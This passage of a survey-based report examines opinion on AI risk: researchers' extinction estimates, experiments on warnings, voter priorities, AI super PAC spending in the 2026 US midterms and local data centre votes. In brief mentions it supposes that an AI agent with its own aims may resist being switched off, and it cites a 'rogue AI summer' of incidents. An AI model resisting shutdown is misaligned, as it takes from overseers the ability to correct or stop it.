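Young people's reasons probably have more to do with work than with extinction, although Gallup didn't ask about extinction. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. But 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expect the same, so fear for jobs can't be the whole explanation. British students seem both hopeful and alarmed. In the King's College London study, a third expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest, but 43% called AI a positive for humanity.

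### AI researchers

People who work on AI are far more optimistic than the public about how it will affect them personally. When Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected to be harmed. Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that a third of the public weren't sure, and compared them to undecided voters. She also accepted that people who thought AI harmful might have left the field, which may explain some of the experts' optimism.

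Many AI researchers who expect large benefits from AI also see high risks. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% of them as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known survey of researchers' estimates of the risk dates from autumn 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...", and the median answer was 5%. Others received a narrower question, which covered only cases where this happened because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely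 than the broader one, so many of these numbers must have been rough guesses. Still, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Some researchers disliked being asked, including Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special access to the future. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Someone who designs image-recognition software has no proven skill at forecasting the fate of humanity, so the 5% figure is poor evidence of the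 true risk, but it is quite good evidence that worry about extinction isn't confined to a few eccentrics.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked authors of recent AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4%, a figure Nature reported in April 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

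The 3.4% is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give a risk a meaningful probability without ranking it first. For example, a researcher who is nearly certain of misinformation and gives extinction a 5% probability might well name misinformation as the biggest concern.

At least 38% of researchers in one survey gave an outcome as bad as extinction a chance of one in ten or more, while 3.4% in the other named existential risk as their main worry. If the two groups held similar views, about a third of all researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome but named a different main worry. The real overlap is uncertain, because the surveys recruited different people and those already worried about extinction may have been more willing to answer AI Impacts. But the 3.4% figure doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible. The policy advice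 doesn't follow from it either, because how much a government should spend on preventing a disaster depends on how likely and how bad the disaster would be, not on how many people worry about it most.

The 3.4% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, in a separate category with 4.0%. Combined, the two would account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into both. At 7.4%, this would be the fourth most common worry, just ahead of jobs. A member of the team acknowledged in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment had shaped the categories. Even so, no reasonable way of sorting the answers would make loss of control the main worry of most researchers.

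In one Pew survey, 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. When asked to explain why in their own words, 27% of that group cited the erosion of human abilities and relationships, the most common answer. Only 17% of the group, or about a tenth of all adults, cited loss of control. Yet in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, the median American estimated a 15% chance of extinction from AI, which was higher than the estimates AI researchers gave to AI Impacts.

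### Why researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about AI's risks partly because they disagree about how capable it will become. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at almost any intellectual task, was inevitable, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who don't expect AGI to be built have less reason to worry about controlling it. The doubters were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). These answers predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so there are probably fewer doubters now.

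But expectations about capability can't explain everything, since the great majority of researchers who thought general intelligence inevitable still named another worry. Severin Field looked for further causes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Engineers can switch off and repair a dangerous tool, but an agent with its own aims may have reasons to resist.

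Field also found that many experts didn't know the arguments for the second view. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

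A survey of 111 people at a single point in time can't show whether reading about safety makes researchers worry more. It may, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and those who think it silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and comparing their views with those of the other half.

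## What changes people's minds about AI risk, and can warnings backfire?

Experiments on the general public suggest that hearing the case for AI risk makes people more worried, at least for a few minutes. It is less clear whether the effect lasts, or whether people who become more worried act on it.

### Warnings in experiments

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes one of the more informative tests, Johanna's master's project at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began frighteningly and ended hopefully.

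She then asked people to rate the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article had the largest effect. Among its readers, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were only a third as likely to choose 1. Because people were randomly assigned their articles, the article very probably caused the difference. Johanna advises some caution about these results, because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

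Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found that it hardly does. They also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. The 97 people who passed a comprehension test afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change in opinion some 147,000 times better than no change for AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for safety testing. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result for testing is less certain because people answered different questions about it before and after reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried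 about losing control of AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a simpler test in April 2023, with 350 Americans in seven groups of 50. Each group read or watched one news item and answered the question about likely causes of human extinction before and after. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% of people gave AI a more prominent place in their second answer. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed an essay in Time by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

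An effect is unsurprising, because people who are asked again what might wipe out humanity, just after watching a report about AI doing so, can easily guess which answer the researchers have in mind. Perhaps the more notable result is that even the most effective item did not shift about half of its audience on this measure, although a few of them must have already ranked AI first.

A live audience gave a similar result. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after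 the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

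The audience was not typical, since 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The difference between newcomers and experts still suggests that the arguments most affect people who are new to them, because familiarity had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the talk.

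Johanna, Hou and colleagues, the Observatory, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions straight after the message, so any alarm they found may have faded within days.

### Events outside the survey

Survey participants are paid to read a warning to the end. Outside a survey, people may skip the warning for other news, and they will also hear from those who think it is nonsense.

Google searches give a rough idea of how much attention warnings attract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, but even then they were few. The Bletchley summit had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the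 news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. His death apparently led more people to look for information about regulation than the statement had. However, Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile, and they reflect people's curiosity rather than their beliefs.

The incidents of summer 2026 and the industry's warnings that September were a bigger test. Most polls from those months can't show whether opinion moved, because the pollsters hadn't asked the same question before. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. A few American polls did repeat earlier questions.

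| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Names AI among three possible causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, August 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, around September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, around September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

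The 10-point rise the Observatory found covers the summer but not the September warnings. The Observatory tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI combined with what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and its media coverage. That is plausible, but the rise was measured with two samples of about 300 volunteers.

YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, and concern among all adults had already begun to rise in 2025, so much of the increase among liberals may have come before the summer. Liberals and conservatives also lived through the same summer, so the incidents alone can't explain why only one group is more worried than it was in 2023. If the incidents did matter, people must have interpreted them differently depending on their politics or where they got their news.

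Quinnipiac University's flat result isn't strong evidence that the warnings failed, because the question was about daily life, not human survival. A real shift in 2026 is plausible, but these polls don't establish it, and they can't separate the effect of the September warnings from that of other events that year.

### Fatalism

A warning could do harm even when people believe it, if they conclude that nothing can be done. In June 2026, The Argument found that 25% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not count AI among their two most important issues. Some may have given up hope. Others may have called extinction likely without much conviction, or had more urgent problems, such as paying the rent.

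Hou and colleagues' result on safety testing is a more direct sign of fatalism. If alarming articles convince people that tests don't work, some may decide that nothing else would work either. But they could just as reasonably want something stronger than tests.

In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did. Both the frightening article and the hopeful one made people somewhat more likely to say they would read about AI risks or talk about them, so fear did not make people passive. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. People's belief that regulation would be effective helped to explain that support, and the hopeful article seems to have strengthened that belief. Campaigners for regulation therefore have some reason to explain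 how it would work as well as why it is needed.

An April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities also suggests that people who expect disaster don't give up on preventing it. Support for a pause was higher among respondents who considered extinction within 50 years more likely, though their support for regulation by a federal agency was not reliably higher.

Polls taken after the September 2026 warnings show little resignation either. According to Quinnipiac University, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When asked about American AI companies, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred a slowdown. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Telling a pollster that you support safety standards takes little effort,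 so these answers don't show that people would act to get them. But if people had given up on controlling AI, they would probably be less enthusiastic about attempts to control it.

### Distraction from present harms

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* responds to that demand.

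*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Everyone then rated several possible outcomes.

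The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that worries about AI tend to reinforce one another, and this result gives that some support. But in the third experiment the increase was only 0.12 points and could have been due to chance.

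One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had seen the headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck even if no effect were real. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. If extinction warnings distract individuals at all, the effect must be small.

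Extinction warnings may still distract institutions, because a person can worry more about everything at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and charities have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

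Critics often complain that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if warnings did attract money to AI, and perhaps speed up the race to build it, present harms wouldn't necessarily receive less attention. To settle this, someone would need to trace what funders and regulators stopped doing when they took up extinction risk.

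### Distrust of the companies

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who sell AI, which makes their motives easy to question. An essay in the science magazine Undark suggests that they lead the call to focus on existential risk partly because pointing to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms and costs AI already imposes.

Many people distrust AI developers. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

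But distrust of the companies doesn't seem to stop people from believing that AI is dangerous. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47% were both. People can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits that its product may be dangerous, since companies don't normally promote their products that way. They may also be more afraid of a dangerous technology when they distrust the people in charge of it.

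But credibility does matter. Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect. In the Observatory's test, news items from more trusted outlets generally did more to bring AI to mind as a cause of extinction. Over 80% of people had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News, whose two items had the smallest effect on that measure. But the items also differed in content, and one of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns over AI. It still raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 8 points, as much as The Economist's item did.

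None of these studies gave people the same warning from different speakers, such as a chief executive and an independent scientist. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much less persuasive a warning is when it comes from a company.

### Speaking of extinction or of nearer harms

Campaigners who believe AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to say so in public. Some would say it plainly, while others would start with dangers people can already see.

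The best evidence for starting with nearer harms is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in random sets of four. Participants picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

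Trippenbach and colleagues (some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI) give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Job losses are easier to imagine. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

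They also argue that nearer harms can lead to laws that reduce catastrophic risk. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots might persuade legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that legislators could stop at parental controls. Another difficulty is that people in their focus groups who feared for their jobs seldom saw this as a political issue, and many felt it was up to them to retrain.

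The message test also has limits. It compared messages with each other but had no control group that saw none, so even the existential risk messages may have made people more willing to act. It measured what people thought would motivate them, not what they did. Each theme had only three messages, so one could skew the average. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people turn away from reminders of death.

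One argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that it requires different remedies from AI's other risks. A law that protects teenagers from chatbots could leave a company free to build superintelligence. The Observatory wrote in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, its report on a December 2025 survey, that majority support was still unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, though not for regulation aimed at problems such as job loss. If so, people who join a campaign because of jobs may not object when legislators drop the clauses about loss of control. Some evidence also suggests that plain speaking works. The newcomers at Harvard responded to an unusually blunt message, and Johanna's frightening article raised support for a pause the most.

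*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a possible precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with mobilising the public, but they note that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of the Second World War. Nothing comparable had happened with AI by October 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test. The incidents of 2026 were far less terrible, but they may have made loss of control easier to imagine, so the test would be worth running again.

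The two sides partly measured different things. The message test measured which messages would make people act on AI in general, while the experiments that support plain speaking measured belief in extreme risk and support for a pause. A campaigner who wants any AI law at all should probably start with jobs and children. One who wants limits on superintelligence will at some point have to explain why it is dangerous, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this wouldn't make people care less about AI's other harms.

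## Does concern about AI affect how people vote?

Most American voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't rank it among their top issues. In the June 2026 poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both.

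These figures imply that about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. With percentages this small, rounding alone could account for the difference, so thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little or no effect on how people ranked it. About two-thirds of the people who made AI a top issue didn't think extinction likely, so they were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

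### Why so few people make it a priority

The simplest explanation is that many of the 27% didn't believe it very firmly. Someone who really expected AI to kill her children would probably rank it above petrol prices. Their answers about extinction had little connection with their priorities, as one would expect if many were only agreeing with what the pollster offered.

Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once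 the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. If he is right, AI's low ranking today is a poor predictor of how voters would react after a disaster. But the comparison is imperfect, because voters in 2022 knew which party to blame.

There is less evidence that voters feel powerless. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, did meet people who felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". But Mamo described these people as angry, and angry people often vote. Experiments have also found that frightening articles about AI increase support for restrictions, which would be surprising if resignation were widespread.

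Voters may also see no difference between the parties. When AP-NORC asked in September 2026 which party people trusted on AI, the most common answer was "neither". Even Donald Trump's supporters had often not noticed what he was doing about AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that month, 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, while almost none were unsure about his performance as president. A lack of choice is a good reason not to base a vote on AI, but it explains The Argument's result less well, because people can call an issue important even when no party offers what they want.

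The most likely reasons therefore seem to be that people aren't sure the disaster will happen and that they expect it to be far off, though the poll can't separate the two. A pollster could separate them by asking people how sure they are and how soon they expect the disaster. If distance in time is the main reason, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI much higher than those who expect it in a century.

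### Support for slowing down

Large majorities of Americans support controls on AI when pollsters ask about them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards, while 9% opposed them. Given four options for the pace of development, 77% chose either a slowdown or a temporary stop.

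Surveys by other organisations had similar results, though some of the sponsors have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a survey in October 2025 in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. The increase was 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30.

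It is unclear how much of this support would remain if people heard arguments about the downsides. Quinnipiac University's question on standards mentions one downside, slower development. But 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and for them a delay would be a benefit. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show that people would give up anything they value.

Falling behind China is probably a better test, because it is the reason Trump gives for opposing a slowdown. *Trump and AI* asked people whether they prioritized safety or innovation, and 73% of Republicans chose safety while 18% chose innovation. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a different poll, which asked whether to make AI safe or to develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42%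 to 42%.

Some of that difference must come from who answered, since MAGA voters are Trump's most loyal supporters and are more likely than other Republicans to share his view. The mention of China probably mattered too. Competition with China seems to matter less to people who aren't MAGA voters. In the AP-NORC poll, Ortutay and Sanders report, slightly under half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, while eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. However, respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

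Respondents in these surveys also didn't have to weigh safety against their own money, and some of the 86% would surely change their minds if stricter rules raised the price of software.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of 3 November 2026, for Congress and many state governorships, were the first national elections in which both sides of the argument over AI spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

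The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name). Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

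Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, using slightly earlier records, puts the total at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

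Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear victory for the industry. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and its candidate still lost, which doesn't suggest that either side's money was decisive. Perhaps the main lesson for other politicians was that writing an AI safety law could bring $15 million of help as well as $8 million of hostile advertising.

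After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He and the campaign-finance experts he interviewed think the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. They could also have been copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spend small amounts on candidates who are certain to win. This earns goodwill and produces an impressive success rate, but the rate can be misleading. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main crypto network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

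AI groups spent money on nine of the competitive races that had clear winners by the morning after the vote, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
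| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
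| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

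The table doesn't really support Public First's claim that the election was "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won eight of the nine races and took control of Congress the same night, so the AI groups mostly lost where they had backed Republicans. Public First's own money went to a Republican who lost in Alabama. The results would probably have been much the same if no voter had cared about AI.

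South Carolina comes closest to an exception. Leading the Future spent more there than on any other competitive general election ($4.8 million, according to Stan), and Andrews made the industry part of her campaign by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". But she was attacking data centres, the warehouses of computers used to train and run AI, which voters can dislike without having any opinion about superintelligence.

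The industry was disappointed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. The results didn't show that either opposing or supporting AI regulation wins elections.

### Data centres as a voting issue

When Americans voted directly on data centres, the side that wanted restrictions almost always won. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, and that side won 40. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a slightly different count and found that it won 46 of 47, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions that had opened farmland to data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

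The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The wording may explain the result, since restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine measures, including Harwood's, where it didn't. The difference could also reflect what the measures did, since some banned data centres and others only changed how a town approved them.

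These towns were not a random sample of the country. Opponents had gathered signatures to force some of the votes, so contests were more likely where people already felt strongly. But dislike of data centres is common elsewhere too. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having one built in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

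Voters' reasons had little to do with losing control of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. General unease about AI may still have contributed. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks it influenced how people saw data centres. Focus group participants called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance.

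Concern about data centres differs from concern about extinction in nearly every way that might explain The Argument's result. Data centres are close by, their effects are immediate, and a ballot measure lets residents stop one without waiting for a party to take up the cause. The contrast suggests that people will act on an AI-related concern when these conditions hold, but it doesn't show which condition matters most.

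It is harder to say whether data centres changed who won. The post-election polls seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. But CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The libertarian magazine Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), drawing on the exit polls, called them a top issue for the majority.

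Both findings can be true. Cygnal asked about AI and compared it with other issues, while exit poll respondents were asked about data centres and could call several things major factors. A voter who chose a candidate mainly because of grocery prices could also call data centres a major factor. CBS News notes that data centres weren't the most crucial issue. The exit polls are closer to measuring prompted concern, while Cygnal's question is closer to measuring salience.

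Democrats seem to have had the advantage on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that they led by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in that result, publicised the poll. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio, where he called his opponent "the face of data centers". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger over data centres helped the party win.

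Opposition to data centres may have affected the vote, but Democrats did well almost everywhere in that election. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted predominantly for Republicans. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Two results can't prove anything, but they are what one would expect if party mattered much more than data centres.

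To measure how concern about AI affects voting, researchers would have to identify people whose votes it changed. They could interview the same voters before and after a developer announces a project nearby, or compare places that narrowly won a proposed site with places that narrowly lost one. An exit poll can't do this, because people are poor judges of why they voted, and many choose a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's reasons.

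Abbott's and Shapiro's change of position may be more informative than their election results. Mamo took it as a sign that they felt public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polls. If he is right, concern about data centres affected what politicians did before anyone had voted. But voters wanted fewer buildings in their area. A company that can't build in Wilmington can try another state, and a ban on construction doesn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

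### Expectations for 2028

Only 1% of voters in the midterms named AI as the issue driving their vote, yet the next day OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026) that AI was already the "number-one issue" of the 2028 presidential election. OpenAI benefits when people think its technology will transform everything. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which 81% of voters called it essential or important for the 2028 candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs, but voters would probably say the same about most subjects a pollster raised.

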